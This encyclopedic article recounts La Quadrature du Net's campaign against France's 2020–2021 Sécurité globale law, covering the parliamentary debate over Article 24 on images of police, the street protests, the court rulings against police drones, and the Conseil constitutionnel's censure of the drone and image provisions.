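# La Quadrature du Net and the fight over France's Sécurité globale law, 2020–2021

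## The Sécurité globale bill and La Quadrature du Net

The Sécurité globale ("overall security") law is a French statute on policing. President Emmanuel Macron promulgated it on 25 May 2021, seven months after deputies of his majority had introduced it in the National Assembly. The bill was meant to give municipal police and private guards a larger part in security work, legalise police drones, widen the use of body cameras and shared video, and punish some sharing of images of police officers. La Quadrature du Net (LQDN), an association that defends digital rights and freedoms, opposed the bill from its first weeks. It fought the bill in court, in Parliament, in a coalition with journalists' unions and rights groups, and before the Conseil constitutionnel, which can review whether a law is constitutional before promulgation. The Conseil struck out parts of the law on 20 May 2021.

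### Where the bill came from

In March 2018 Prime Minister Édouard Philippe asked Alice Thourot and Jean-Michel Fauvergue, two deputies of the governing party, La République en marche, how the state's police should share the work with everyone else who provides security in France. Fauvergue had once led an elite police unit, which is why LQDN's Bastien Le Querrec later spoke of "a law by the police, for the police" in The Nation's *The Fight Against France's Global Security Law Is Far From Over*.

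They submitted their report on the "security continuum", with more than eighty proposals, on 11 September 2018. This doctrine holds that national police, municipal police and private guards should work as a single system. According to *Le lobbying autour de la loi sécurité globale*, a study by HATVP, the public authority that keeps France's register of lobbyists, the doctrine also covers closer work with the companies that sell these forces equipment and technology.

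A first bill, Thourot, Fauvergue and Le Gendre's *Proposition de loi vers une sécurité globale* (2020), followed on 14 January 2020. It dealt with municipal police and private security and was never debated. Its sponsors withdrew it on 14 October and tabled a larger one on 20 October. According to the committee report on the new bill, Fauvergue, Thourot and Khedher's *Rapport sur la proposition de loi relative à la sécurité globale* (2020), protecting police officers had become a pressing theme in the meantime, and the police had flown more drones during the spring lockdown without any legal framework written for them. Some encyclopedia pages wrongly name Jean Castex as the bill's author. He was prime minister by then, and his formal part was to send the finished law to the Conseil constitutionnel.

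Much of the October text still came from the 2018 report. Article 1 set up a trial that let larger municipal police forces record more offences themselves, such as driving without a licence or drug use. Article 14 let prefects, the state's representatives in each department, authorise private guards to watch for terrorist acts on the public street. Article 20 gave municipal police wider access to images from street cameras. The provisions that drew the most opposition were new. Parliament renumbered the articles as the bill grew from 32 articles to 80, and sources use both sets of numbers.

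| Provision | October 2020 bill | Text adopted in April 2021 | What the first version did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body cameras | Article 21 | Article 45 | Allowed live transmission of the images and let officers view their own recordings |
| Drones | Article 22 | Article 47 | Created a legal framework for public authorities to film from the air |
| Images of police | Article 24 | Article 52 | Made it an offence to spread an officer's face or other identifying details with intent to harm |

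### The supporters' case

The Assembly's law committee took up the bill in the first days of November 2020. Less than three weeks earlier a terrorist had murdered the teacher Samuel Paty in Conflans-Sainte-Honorine, and on 29 October another had killed three people in a church in Nice. Several deputies referred to these attacks when they spoke on the bill.

The supporters' oldest argument was coordination. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 17* (2020), the record of the committee's debate on 4 November, Fauvergue defends the phrase "sécurité globale" as the only one that covers all 430,000 people who protect persons and property in France. Éric Poulliat, speaking for the majority party, gave a slightly higher total: 250,000 in the state's forces, nearly 23,000 municipal police and nearly 175,000 private guards. Municipal officers had stopped the attacker in Nice, so there was little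 need that week to argue for treating them as full partners. For the private sector, the bill's sponsors pointed to the 2024 Olympics, which would require mass recruitment. Their bill therefore restricted subcontracting and tightened background checks while giving guards more duties.

The interior minister, Gérald Darmanin, had put the government's view to the same committee two days earlier, according to the Assemblée nationale record of 2 November. He thanked the deputies for carrying out his promise to the police that nobody would throw them to the wolves on social media. He cited Magnanville, where a terrorist killed two police officers in front of their child in 2016, but conceded that nobody knew whether social media had played any part in the attack. The attack illustrates the danger officers face, but it is weak evidence that banning the spread of their images would reduce that danger.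 Fauvergue promised that journalists could go on working as before, since the offence covered only malicious intent.

On cameras, Darmanin argued that an officer who has just faced violent dealers in the dark cannot always write an accurate report from memory, and that watching the footage would help. On drones, he said that one machine could do more than a hundred officers against some kinds of crime, and that both the CNIL, the French data protection authority, and the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, had called for rules. The two sides nearly agreed about the facts on this last point. Fauvergue and colleagues wrote that the authorities were filming from the air "in the absence of a dedicated framework". LQDN, which had already won a court ban on police drones in Paris that May, said the filming was illegal. They disagreed about whether to give the practice a legal basis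 or stop it.

Some politicians on the right and in the centre also had doubts. Éric Diard, of the conservative Les Républicains, thought the bill gave private security companies too much, but he regretted that it included no trial of facial recognition. Laurence Vichnievsky, of the centrist MoDem, an ally of the government, wanted Article 24 to cover only threats to an officer's physical safety because she thought extending it to psychological harm was disproportionate.

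The HATVP counted 30 registered organisations that declared lobbying on the law, most of them professional bodies in the security sector. Axon, which makes stun guns, wanted rules that made it easier for municipal police to use them. The Association nationale de la vidéoprotection, a trade body for video surveillance, made requests that included experiments with artificial intelligence in security. The national bar council and Amnesty International lobbied on the other side.

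### The path through Parliament

The government invoked the accelerated procedure on 26 October 2020, six days after the bill's sponsors tabled it. This allowed the government to call a joint committee of deputies and senators to settle the chambers' differences after one reading in each chamber, instead of the usual two. The Assembly passed the bill on 24 November by 388 votes to 104, after marches against it had begun, and the Senate passed an amended version on 18 March 2021. The joint committee then agreed a common text, which the Senate approved on 7 April (241 to 98) and the Assembly on 15 April (75 to 33). Parliament added the words "preserving freedoms" to the title during the bill's passage.

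Critics objected to the speed, but they objected more to the bill being a *proposition de loi*, introduced by members of Parliament, rather than a *projet de loi*, introduced by the government. The government must attach an impact study to its own bills and first obtain an opinion from the Conseil d'État, which advises on draft laws as well as judging cases. Neither requirement applies to members' bills. The president of the chamber can ask the Conseil d'État for an opinion on a member's bill, but there was none for this one. On 2 November, Cécile Untermaier, a Socialist, complained to Darmanin that deputies were about to legislate on civil liberties without an impact study or legal advice.

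The national human rights commission (CNCDH) made the complaint most fully in its statement of 13 November, *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurité globale* (2020). It argued that the government had backed a members' bill instead of taking responsibility for its policy in a bill of its own, which deprived Parliament and the public of a debate on the consequences. The commission added that nobody had consulted it, the CNIL or the Défenseur des droits, the public ombudsman for rights. A week earlier, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, the country's best-known human rights league, had said in *L'obsession sécuritaire* (2020) that the accelerated procedure in effect pushed legislators aside.

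The objection is weak in law, because the deputies who proposed the bill broke no rule, but it is fairly strong as a description of what happened. Yaël Braun-Pivet, who chaired the committee and belonged to the majority, said in opening the hearing that they had worked closely with the interior ministry, and Darmanin presented Article 24 as the fulfilment of his promise. MoDem's position was also awkward. On the morning of 4 November, one of its deputies, Philippe Latombe, told the committee that changes to a counter-terrorism law were too sensitive to make by amendment, without an impact study and the opinion of the Conseil d'État. Later that morning, his group supported the Sécurité globale bill, which had neither.

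Thourot answered that she and Fauvergue had worked on the subject for two years and held more than two hundred hearings around France. This is a good answer on municipal police and private guards, the subject of their 2018 mission, but a much weaker one on drones and images of police, which Thourot and Fauvergue themselves said were added to the project later. The committee did have some outside scrutiny in time, since the Défenseur des droits published a critical opinion on its own initiative on 3 November.

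### La Quadrature du Net and Technopolice

LQDN had by then worked on surveillance and online freedoms for about a decade. A reviewer in La Vie des idées (2025) calls it the activist voice on these matters for some fifteen years. It had opposed the intelligence laws of 2015 in Parliament and then in court. On 6 October 2020, in one of those cases, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the French requirement that operators keep everybody's connection data. On the morning the committee opened its debate on Sécurité globale, Didier Paris, a deputy from the majority, mentioned LQDN among the litigants behind recent European rulings.

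In September 2019, La Quadrature du Net started Technopolice, a campaign to collect information about automated surveillance in France. LQDN also uses the name for that kind of policing. Much of the work relies on French citizens' right to see administrative documents. La Quadrature du Net's *Surveillance* explains that the association uses this right to request files from public authorities and to read the tenders and specifications for local projects. In the summer of 2020, it published a town-by-town map of the systems it had found. Some other researchers used the material, including the Observatoire des multinationales, whose study of the surveillance industry drew on documents that LQDN and Technopolice had put online.

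La Quadrature du Net (LQDN) also took its campaign to court, with mixed results (*Bilan d'activités 2020*, 2021). In January 2020 it sued over Marseille's "Safe City" project, which involved software to analyse images from street cameras. It lost in March on procedural grounds and sued again in December. In February it stopped a test of facial recognition gates at two secondary schools in the south of France. In August it challenged the police's use of facial recognition on their criminal records file, and in the autumn it lost a case against a government identity app that also used facial recognition.

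LQDN wrote in the same report that this fieldwork had given it "a privileged position" from which to criticise the bill. It had an interest in telling its own general assembly so, but its first analysis of the text, published on 29 October 2020 and later translated as La Quadrature du Net's *Global Security Law* (2020), lends the claim some support. Article 21 dealt with who could see body-camera footage and when. LQDN read it together with a power the police had held since 2012, to run facial recognition against a file of some 8 million photographs. It argued that live images from a demonstration would let a command post identify people in the crowd and direct officers towards them. The bill did not mention facial recognition, so LQDN was predicting how the police would use the footage, and someone who knew only the bill would have found that prediction hard to make.

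LQDN's arguments may also have reached the committee. Six days after LQDN published them, the Socialist deputy Marietta Karamanli told the committee that live body-camera images would permit automated analysis of the people filmed, that spoken communication was good enough for keeping order, and that Germany relied on dialogue and de-escalation. All three points closely resemble ones LQDN had made, though Karamanli did not name the association and could have arrived at them independently.

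### How constitutional review works

Only the president of the Republic, the prime minister, the president of either chamber, or a group of at least 60 deputies or 60 senators can refer a new law to the Conseil constitutionnel, so associations such as LQDN cannot. The referral must come between the final vote and promulgation, and the Conseil normally has a month to rule. Castex and more than 60 deputies made referrals on 20 April 2021. The Conseil's *Décision n° 2021-817 DC* (2021) lists Valérie Rabault, Jean-Luc Mélenchon and André Chassaigne, who led the three left-wing groups in the Assembly, first among the deputies.

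Anyone may send the Conseil a written argument, called an external contribution, while it reviews a law, but the Conseil need not answer it. LQDN joined a collective contribution, Ligue des droits de l'Homme's *Contribution extérieure sur la loi pour une sécurité globale préservant les libertés* (2021), with unions of judges and lawyers, a housing association and two trade union federations. Amnesty International France (2021) sent its own, opposing the articles on drones and on images of police.

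LQDN had recent reason to think that sending observations to the Conseil constitutionnel was worthwhile. It had done so in 2020 for the Avia law, which would have forced online platforms to remove reported content within 24 hours, or in some cases one hour. The Conseil struck down nearly all of the law that June. LQDN concluded that the Conseil had become the main, perhaps the only, check on the government's legislation.

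The Conseil censures any provision it finds unconstitutional, which prevents the provision from taking effect. It can also uphold a provision with a reservation of interpretation, meaning the provision is constitutional only if courts and officials read it as the Conseil states. The Conseil used such a reservation here to limit municipal police to images from cameras in their own town or group of towns.

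A provision can also be rejected regardless of its merits. Article 45 of the Constitution requires an amendment at first reading to have at least an indirect link with the bill as tabled. The rule stops governments and members from attaching unrelated measures to whatever bill is before Parliament, where few people would look for them. Braun-Pivet applied it before the committee debate began and rejected amendments from every group, including five from the government. Several concerned rural wardens, whom the bill did not mention. She allowed those only where she could link them to something in the text, such as a power it gave to municipal police.

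The Conseil applies the same test after Parliament passes a bill, on its own initiative if necessary, and strikes out any unrelated addition that remains. Parliament can still pass the same measure in another bill. The test starts from the text as tabled, and the articles on body cameras, drones and images of police were already in the bill tabled in October, so opponents had to challenge them on other grounds.

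## Article 24, images of police and the street protests

Article 24 of the bill would have made it an offence to spread images identifying police officers with intent to harm the officers. Deputies amended it, senators replaced it with a different offence, and the Conseil constitutionnel struck that offence down. Article 24 also brought journalists, and then much larger crowds, into the fight against the bill.

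| Version | What it punished | Intent required | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill of October 2020 | Spreading the face "or any other identifying element" of an officer on a police operation | "With the aim" of physical or psychological harm | One year, 45,000 euros |
| Assembly, November 2020 | The same, except for the officer's identification number, and "without prejudice to the right to inform" | A "manifest aim" of such harm | One year, 45,000 euros |
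| Senate and final text, 2021 | "Provocation" to the identification of an officer | A "manifest aim" of such harm | Five years, 75,000 euros |

The bill's sponsors put the offence in the press law of 29 July 1881, which defines the freedom of the press in France and its limits. Éric Diard, who supported the article's aim, thought this choice was clumsy and a possible reason for the outcry.

Some on the right wanted to go much further. An earlier bill in the Assemblée nationale would have punished any sharing of officers' images, whatever the purpose, and set minimum sentences. *Amendement no CL127* (Ciotti, Abad and colleagues, 2020) would have deleted the words about intent from Article 24, but the law committee rejected it. The intent requirement was therefore all that separated the article from a general ban on sharing identifiable images of officers, and most of the later argument was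 about whether it would work in practice.

### Officers and their families

Darmanin gave the fullest defence of the article on 20 November 2020, when the whole Assembly debated it. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral* (2020), he described a 26-year-old officer whom bystanders filmed during an identity check in Paris. People posted the video on Twitter and Facebook, asked for the officers' home addresses, and suggested a bullet in the head. He also described an activist who followed police officers, noted their number plates and offered on Facebook to supply names and addresses from a file. Fauvergue said such cases had been increasing for two or three years, and that people had threatened officers' children outside their schools.

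Opponents replied that this conduct was already illegal. Laurence Vichnievsky, a former investigating judge, counted nine existing offences that would cover it. Frédérique Dumas, from a small centrist group, pointed out that the penal code already punished a death threat against an officer with up to five years in prison, compared with one year under Article 24. La Vie des idées (2021) argued that the 1881 law had covered the same behaviour from the start.

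Darmanin answered that the existing offences covered threats, while the new one would cover people who exposed an officer to a hostile public without making a threat themselves. His example was Copwatch, a site that published officers' photographs with their names and sometimes their addresses. This gap in the law was real, but narrower than his speech implied. Existing law already covered the post about a bullet in the head, so the offer to look up officers in a file is a better example, because it contains no threat. Even Marine Le Pen, whose far-right party wanted stronger protection for the police, said the Assembly might not have needed to debate the article if the authorities had prosecuted threats under the laws they had.

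Other supporters had a broader aim. Jean-Christophe Lagarde, a centre-right deputy, argued that the public needed to see how an operation went but not to recognise anyone in it, since only investigators and judges should know who the officers were. His argument would justify blurring every face, which Article 24 did not require. Darmanin and Fauvergue both insisted that journalists and ordinary citizens could still film the police and publish the pictures unblurred. Paula Forteza, who had left the majority, remarked that the official reading of the article had shifted during the week.

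### Intent, and who judges it on the street

Darmanin stressed that only a prosecutor could open a case and only a judge could convict. His opponents worried about what police would do before that. An officer who sees someone filming him has to guess why, and if he suspects malice he may stop the filming or seize the phone. A court might clear the person months later, but by then the event is over and there is no footage of it. The CNCDH's *Avis sur la proposition de loi relative à la sécurité globale* (2020) criticised the article for this risk to the freedom to inform "on the ground".

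The article gave officers no power to forbid filming, and Darmanin said that an officer who tried to do so would be breaking the law and should be punished. But some officers already obstructed cameras, so it was reasonable to expect that a new offence would give them another pretext.

Vichnievsky argued that French criminal law punishes people for what they do, and that guilt normally depends on whether they meant to do it, not why. Publishing a picture is nearly always deliberate, but Article 24 made the crime depend on the motive for publishing it. She warned that this, together with the idea of psychological harm, might breach the constitutional rule that offences must be clearly defined. Le Pen had earlier thought judges would struggle with the idea of psychological harm, and Darmanin had replied that the penal code used the term. Vichnievsky accepted that, but said the code used it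 for offences that did not depend on motive. Diard raised the practical problem that someone might post a video in good faith and others might then reuse it to hunt down the officer.

Several deputies listed cases that they thought would have stayed hidden without pictures, including those of Cédric Chouviat, a delivery driver who died after a police arrest in January 2020, and Alexandre Benalla, an aide to Macron who was filmed hitting protesters in 2018. On the government's reading, Article 24 would not have applied to people who published such footage without intending to harm the officers. Critics argued that people would hold back footage rather than risk finding out whether the law covered them.

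### From the coordination to the marches

Journalists' unions and rights groups formed the #StopLoiSécuritéGlobale coordination on 8 November 2020. The press already objected to a plan for policing demonstrations that the interior ministry had published in September. The plan required reporters, like everyone else, to leave when the police ordered a crowd to disperse.

On 17 November, as the full Assembly began debating the bill, its opponents gathered outside. The police used a water cannon, which Dolidze photographed (*Sécurité globale ?*, 2020). Three days later, Éric Coquerel, of the left-wing La France insoumise, told the Assembly that a senior officer had asked reporters for their press cards and ordered them to leave. He said police had hit some journalists and detained others, including one from the public channel France 3, and that the minister had responded that the journalists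 had not registered with the police prefecture. Coquerel opposed the bill, but the France 3 journalist's detention was public knowledge by then, and it made the promise that reporters could work as before much harder to believe.

On 20 November, the government amended the article to extend its protection to municipal police, require the aim of causing harm to be "manifest", and add the opening words "without prejudice to the right to inform". Stéphane Mazars, who spoke for the majority party, welcomed the reference to the right to inform but thought it legally superfluous. About half of MoDem's deputies still wanted to delete the article. Guillaume Larrivé, of Les Républicains, complained that the law committee had not met to examine the new wording and that nobody had consulted the Conseil d'État. The Assembly still adopted the article. UPP (2020), the main union of professional photographers,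 then drafted a template letter to deputies, acknowledging the vote but arguing that the article gravely endangered fundamental freedoms.

The next day, police officers followed Michel Zecler, a Black music producer, into his Paris studio and beat him for several minutes. They accused him of attacking them, and he spent two days in custody. The studio's security camera had recorded the beating. The news site Loopsider published the footage on 26 November, two days after the Assembly had passed the whole bill, and prosecutors brought charges against the officers. The publishers wanted to expose a crime, so Article 24, as its supporters read it, would not have applied to them. But the case showed how a recording could disprove a false police account.

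The largest marches of the campaign took place two days later, on 28 November. The interior ministry counted 133,000 people across France, including 46,000 in Paris, while the organisers counted 500,000, including 200,000 in Paris. The ministry counted about 52,000 nationwide on 5 December and 34,000 on 16 January 2021, when the organisers counted 200,000. The two sets of figures differ too much to reconcile, but both show the crowds shrinking after November. The campaign continued into the spring, with the Coordination nationale #StopLoiSécuritéGlobale calling for a week of action around the Senate debate in *Mobilisation générale du 13 au 20 mars pour nos libertés !* (2021).

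The government had begun to make concessions before the November marches. Castex promised on 24 November to refer the article to the Conseil constitutionnel himself, and two days later he announced an independent commission to redraft it. He dropped the commission after the presidents of both chambers objected that writing laws was Parliament's job. On 30 November Christophe Castaner, leader of the majority party's deputies and Darmanin's predecessor as interior minister, announced that the majority would rewrite the article completely. But the Assembly had already passed the bill, so the rewriting was left to the Senate, where the right and centre had a majority.

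### La Quadrature du Net in a coalition about the press

LQDN's opposition to the bill began with other provisions. By early November it was summarising the bill in three lines, one each on body cameras, drones and images of police. *Projet de loi "Sécurité Globale"* (Faya, 2020), a post on a forum for free-software users, quotes the summary. LQDN described Article 24 as an attempt to ban the public from sharing images of officers, which overstated the offence because it left out the intent to harm. Of the three measures, Faya singled out the ban on images as the worrying one.

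Many people reacted in the same way. The journalists' simple cause and their audience gave LQDN an opening, but that cause touched only one of the articles LQDN opposed. In its report on the year, LQDN says it joined the coordination to extend the coalition's demands from free expression to surveillance, and it claims "notable success". On 12 November it published a post on 55 organisations opposed to the bill, and 187 organisations, by its own count, eventually signed its mid-November open letter. Its posts of 19 and 24 November both had Technopolice in their titles, while the Assembly and the press were arguing about Article 24.

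The claim of success holds for the coalition. The coordination later also demanded the withdrawal of the articles on body cameras and drones. The Syndicat des Avocats de France (2021), a lawyers' union, reports that when the law reached the Conseil constitutionnel, three journalists' unions sent their own contribution on the articles that affected the press. LQDN and the other signatories of a joint contribution challenged the law as a whole, so groups that did not work mainly on police technology also opposed the surveillance articles.

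Article 24 was more prominent in the wider debate. The government had the Assembly take it out of order so that deputies could discuss it in the afternoon, and it was the only article that Castex referred to the Conseil and the only one that the majority promised to rewrite. Four months later, *Un Président ne devrait pas jouer avec la démocratie* (2021), an account by journalists in the Ligue des droits de l'Homme's magazine, Droits & Libertés, still described it as the article that set off the protests. Without the anger over Article 24, LQDN would probably have had a much smaller audience for its case against drones. But that anger also allowed the government to respond to the protests by changing only that article and leaving the provisions on cameras as they were.

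### The Senate's "provocation to identification"

Marc-Philippe Daubresse, one of the Senate's two rapporteurs, told senators on 18 March that the Assembly's requirement of a "manifest" wish to harm meant nothing and that its clause on the right to inform had no effect (Sénat, *Compte rendu intégral*, 2021). He also accepted that the earlier wording carried an obvious risk of self-censorship by journalists.

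His committee took the offence out of the press law and removed any mention of images. The new crime was "provocation" to "the identification" of an officer, with the manifest aim of physical or psychological harm. It covered police, gendarmes, municipal police and, in the final text, customs officers on an operation. Someone who urged others online to identify an officer so that they could attack him would be guilty even without publishing a photograph.

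Daubresse said nobody could now face prosecution for publishing images. Later in the same speech he said the offence would apply to anyone who spread identifying elements, including images, with intent to harm. Both statements can be true only if an image counts as evidence of a provocation and not as the crime itself. Éliane Assassi, who led the communist group, doubted that judges would make that distinction.

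The rewrite was meant to reassure the press, but moving the offence to the penal code increased the risks for journalists arrested at demonstrations. Darmanin pointed out that the move would allow police to hold suspects in custody and prosecutors to send them for immediate trial, which the original version in the 1881 law did not. The rewrite also raised the maximum prison sentence fivefold.

Jean-Pierre Grand, a senator on the right, wanted to make broadcasters blur officers' faces. He thought the new article was useless because millions of viewers could still see those faces on the evening news. Laurence Harribey, a Socialist, objected that identifying a police officer is not a crime, so it was strange to criminalize inciting people to do it. She added that the text did not specify whether the incitement had to succeed. The Senate adopted the article, which became Article 52 of the final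 law.

### How the Conseil constitutionnel struck it out

In April 2021, Castex asked the Conseil to examine Article 52, as he had promised. His referral made no complaint against the article, and Matignon (2021), the prime minister's office, explained that he wanted to remove any remaining doubt. Left-wing deputies and senators also referred the law, arguing that the offence was vague and that police could interpret it broadly to arrest protesters and journalists merely for filming.

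The Conseil constitutionnel's ruling is in paragraphs 158 to 164 of its decision *Loi pour une sécurité globale préservant les libertés*. The Conseil starts from the principle that Parliament must define crimes clearly and precisely enough to exclude arbitrary decisions. It takes this principle from Article 34 of the Constitution and Article 8 of the Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789. It then finds two defects.

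One of the Conseil's objections concerned the words "in operation". Parliament had made this condition part of the crime, so it had to make its meaning clear. The Conseil could not tell whether the provocation had to happen during the operation, or whether the law also covered attempts to identify officers who had taken part in one earlier. Parliament had not defined an operation either. In the October version, the words had a fairly natural meaning because they described what the officer was doing in the picture. After the senators removed the reference to pictures, it was no longer clear what the words referred to.

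The other defect was that Parliament had not settled whether proving the "manifest aim" required separate evidence that the accused wanted to harm the officer, or whether a court could infer it from the provocation alone. A woman might, for example, post a video of an officer hitting her son and ask for the officer's name so that she could file a complaint. She would risk five years in prison if asking for the name were enough to show a wish to harm, but not if prosecutors had to prove that wish separately. The government had added the word "manifest" to calm the press, and the Senate had kept it although its rapporteur thought it meaningless.

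The Conseil concluded that Parliament had not sufficiently defined the offence and struck out the first paragraph of the article. It therefore saw no need to examine the other complaints and left the question of free expression undecided. It did not rule on the Senate's separate provision against compiling files on public servants for malicious ends. Opponents had won on the vagueness objection that Vichnievsky raised in November, rather than on the free expression objection behind the street protests. The decision created no constitutional right to film the police, and it left Parliament free to try again with a clearer text.

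### The offence in the "separatism" law

Parliament was already considering a similar offence in the bill on respect for the principles of the Republic, commonly called the separatism bill. The government had added it after the murder of Samuel Paty, whose details had circulated online before the attack. Article 18 of that bill punished anyone who revealed information about a person's private, family or professional life that could be used to identify or locate them, in order to expose them or their family to harm. Marie-Pierre de La Gontrie, a Socialist senator, warned in March that Parliament was about to pass two overlapping crimes and should choose between them. Daubresse replied that Article 18 protected everybody while Article 24 protected only police on operations, and that he had deliberately matched the penalties.

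The final version is more precise than Article 52 on the points that troubled the Conseil. It requires the person to have revealed, spread or passed on information, where Article 52 required only a provocation. The person's purpose must be to expose someone to a "direct risk" of harm to people or property that the person "could not have been unaware of". The offence is wider than the one the Conseil had rejected in one respect, because it does not require the officer to be on an operation and so also protects an officer at home.

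The Conseil constitutionnel reviewed the separatism law in August 2021 and left the offence of malicious identification in place. It carries up to three years in prison and a fine of 45,000 euros, or five years and 75,000 euros if the victim is a public official such as a police officer. Three months after the censure, police officers therefore had a specific protection against this offence, with the same maximum penalty as Article 52.

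## Police drones: two court bans, a censured article and a new law

LQDN had been fighting police drones in court for more than five months when the bill's sponsors proposed legalising them in Article 22.

### The lockdown flights

France went into lockdown on 17 March 2020, and from the next day the Paris police flew a drone daily to look for people breaking the rules. After the press reported the flights in late April, LQDN and the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH) sued. LQDN's account, EDRi's *France* (2020), dates the suit to 4 May, but the Tribunal administratif de Paris' *Ordonnance du 5 mai 2020* (2020) records a first filing on 2 May and others on 4 and 5 May. The tribunal rejected the request on 5 May, and both associations appealed to the Conseil d'État.

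They had chosen an emergency procedure that lets a judge order almost any measure to protect a fundamental freedom if the authorities have infringed it in a serious and manifestly illegal way. According to the Conseil d'État's *Ordonnance du 18 mai 2020* (2020), the police had fifteen drones and used four of them for the operation, one at a time, for two or three hours a day on average. Each had a zoom and a loudspeaker. The pilot sent live pictures to a command centre, where an operator could send officers to break up a gathering.

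On 14 May, the day before the hearing, the police described their practice in a note. Pilots were to fly at 80 to 100 metres and film at a wide angle without zooming. The drones no longer carried memory cards. The state argued that pictures taken this way identified nobody and so were not personal data.

The judge accepted that the purpose was legitimate and that flights that followed the note would not in themselves seriously infringe anyone's freedom. But the drones could fly lower than the note allowed, had a zoom, and had no device to prevent an operator from identifying people. The judge therefore treated the pictures as personal data under the EU's 2016 directive on data processing by the police. French law requires a ministerial order or a decree, adopted after a published opinion from the CNIL, before the state may process such data. The government had adopted neither, and the judge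 held that flying the drones without either was a serious and manifestly illegal breach of privacy.

The state had to stop using drones to enforce health rules in Paris until it either adopted such a text or fitted the drones with something that made it impossible to identify people, however the police used them. The order covered no other drone use, so LQDN overstated it when it wrote that, without a decree, "the French police will not be able to use its drones anymore".

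In *Drones : la police interdite de vols* (2020), LDH made the broader objection that a drone inevitably films doorways and the inside of buildings as it passes, whereas the rules for fixed street cameras control where they point and stop them from filming such places. The judge did not need to rule on this objection, because the missing text was enough to decide the case.

### The blurring software

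The police then tried the technical solution. From the end of August 2020 they used software to blur people automatically in live drone video before it reached the command room, and they kept filming demonstrations. In September the Conseil d'État, in its advisory role, told the government that police drone images of people should in principle count as personal data, but it left open an exception for devices that prevented identification.

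LQDN gathered photographs, videos and witness accounts of drones over marches and went back to court on 25 October (Tribunal administratif de Paris, 2020). The tribunal ruled against LQDN on 4 November. It reasoned that because only blurred pictures reached the command room, the police were not processing personal data and needed no legal text to authorise the drones.

The Conseil d'État's *Décision du 22 décembre 2020* (2020) overturned that ruling because of how the system processes video. The drone films the crowd unblurred and sends the video to a server. The software then splits the video into frames, blurs any details that could identify someone, reassembles the video and passes it on. Blurring is therefore one step in a process that begins with filming identifiable people, and blurring the video before the commander sees it does not change the nature of the data originally collected.

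This time LQDN had used a different procedure, which required it to show urgency and a serious doubt about legality. On urgency, the judges cited the number of people the drones could film and the possible harm to the freedom to demonstrate. They added that the minister had offered no evidence that the police needed drones to keep gatherings safe. This was the closest a court had come to finding drones unnecessary. The judges banned the Paris police from using drones to film gatherings on public streets until a legal text authorised it. Unlike the first ban, this one did not allow the police to resume filming by making technical changes.

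The CNIL had separately written to the Interior Ministry about the flights in April 2020, received no answer and opened an inquiry in May. On 9 July its inspectors had the Paris police fly a drone as a test and found that the camera could identify people. The CNIL's *Délibération SAN-2021-003 du 12 janvier 2021* (2021) shows that police in Cergy-Pontoise and gendarmes in Haute-Garonne had also flown drones to enforce the lockdown. The Paris police had also used them to scout places before arrests, watch drug dealing and street racing, and film demonstrations. Some drones flew as low as 30 metres, with cameras that could magnify six to twenty times.

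The CNIL's findings on the software were worse for the ministry than the court's. Pilots still saw clear pictures, which the CNIL accepted as necessary for flying safely, and the police had recorded unblurred video for criminal investigations. The ministry had told the CNIL at a hearing that nobody could get the clear video from the command room stream, but it wrote in a note of 23 November that an engineer with the right permissions could, though the work was "laborious".

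The CNIL sanctioned the Interior Ministry for flying drones without a legal text. According to MediaLaws' *CNIL sanctions Ministry of Interior for unlawful use of drones*, it also sanctioned the ministry for failing to tell the CNIL that the ministry's own impact assessment had found a high risk to people's rights. Bloomberg's *France Bans Police Camera Drones Used to Enforce Lockdown* (2021) reports that the CNIL told the government to stop all camera-drone flights until it had a legal framework or a way to prevent identification.

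These were clear victories for LQDN, but it had won because there were no rules for police drones, and the government was already putting rules through Parliament. Each ruling gave the government another reason to say that the police needed Article 22.

### What the article allowed and why it fell

Article 22 (later Article 47) allowed state forces to film from drones for criminal investigations, with permission from a judicial authority, and for keeping order, with permission from the prefect. Municipal police could do so on a trial basis. Operators could send live pictures to their command post. They could not view the inside of homes or deliberately film the entrances. They had to inform the public, unless circumstances prevented it or doing so would defeat the purpose of the flight.

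A legal text would not have met all of LQDN's objections. Its first suit also complained that the police set no limit on how long they kept images, did not inform the people they filmed and used a tool out of proportion to its purpose. The deputies and senators who referred the law to the Conseil constitutionnel made similar complaints about Article 47. They thought the permitted purposes were too broad and the exceptions to public notice too vague, and objected that the police did not have to show that a drone was necessary. The deputies added that filming demonstrations would infringe the right to express opinions collectively.

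The Conseil constitutionnel accepted the government's main argument, that Parliament may authorise drones to investigate offences and keep order. But because drones are mobile and fly high, they can film a very large number of people anywhere, unnoticed, and follow them over a wide area. The Conseil therefore required special safeguards and listed those that were missing.

Investigators could have used drones for any offence, including petty ones, called *contraventions* in French law. Municipal police could have used them to enforce any order a mayor issued, such as a rule about dogs in a park. Whoever gave permission had to set a duration suited to the circumstances, but the law did not limit the area covered or set a maximum duration, except six months for municipal police.

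The police also did not usually have to show that other cameras were impractical or would put officers in danger. That condition applied only to public gatherings and to investigations of offences carrying less than five years in prison. A prefect could have approved drones to watch a border, a road or a public building without considering whether other means would be enough. The law did not cap the number of drones that the various forces could fly at once.

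The Conseil concluded that Parliament had not fairly balanced public order against privacy, and it struck down the police provisions. It left in place those on drones for rescue and civil protection. Having found this breach, it did not examine the other complaints, including the deputies' argument about demonstrations.

It also struck out the whole of Article 48, on cameras fitted to police and rescue vehicles, boats and crewed aircraft. That article was looser in some ways, since the cameras could film inside buildings as well as their entrances, and officers could decide to use them without asking or even informing any other authority. The public would be notified only by a general announcement from the ministry and a sign on the vehicle, which officers could leave out in many cases. Here too, Parliament had set no limit on duration or area.

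The Conseil constitutionnel's censure of Article 47 went further than its censure of Article 52, because it objected to the surveillance itself as well as to loose drafting. But nearly all the faults it found were missing limits, which the government could add.

### The law of January 2022

The government brought police drones back in a bill on criminal responsibility and internal security, which became law on 24 January 2022, eight months after the censure. The Conseil d'État's *Décision du 30 décembre 2024* (2024), a judgment on the decree implementing the law, sets out the rules for keeping order.

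| Missing in 2021 | Rule since 2022 |
|---|---|
| Narrow purposes | A list of purposes, some with conditions: places must be "particularly exposed" to assault, theft or trafficking, and gatherings must be likely to cause serious disorder |
| A maximum duration | Three months, renewable; for a gathering, only as long as it lasts |
| A limit on area | The prefect sets an area no larger than strictly necessary |
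| A duty to consider other means | Use must be "strictly necessary"; the Conseil constitutionnel added that the prefect must first rule out less intrusive means, unless these would seriously endanger officers |
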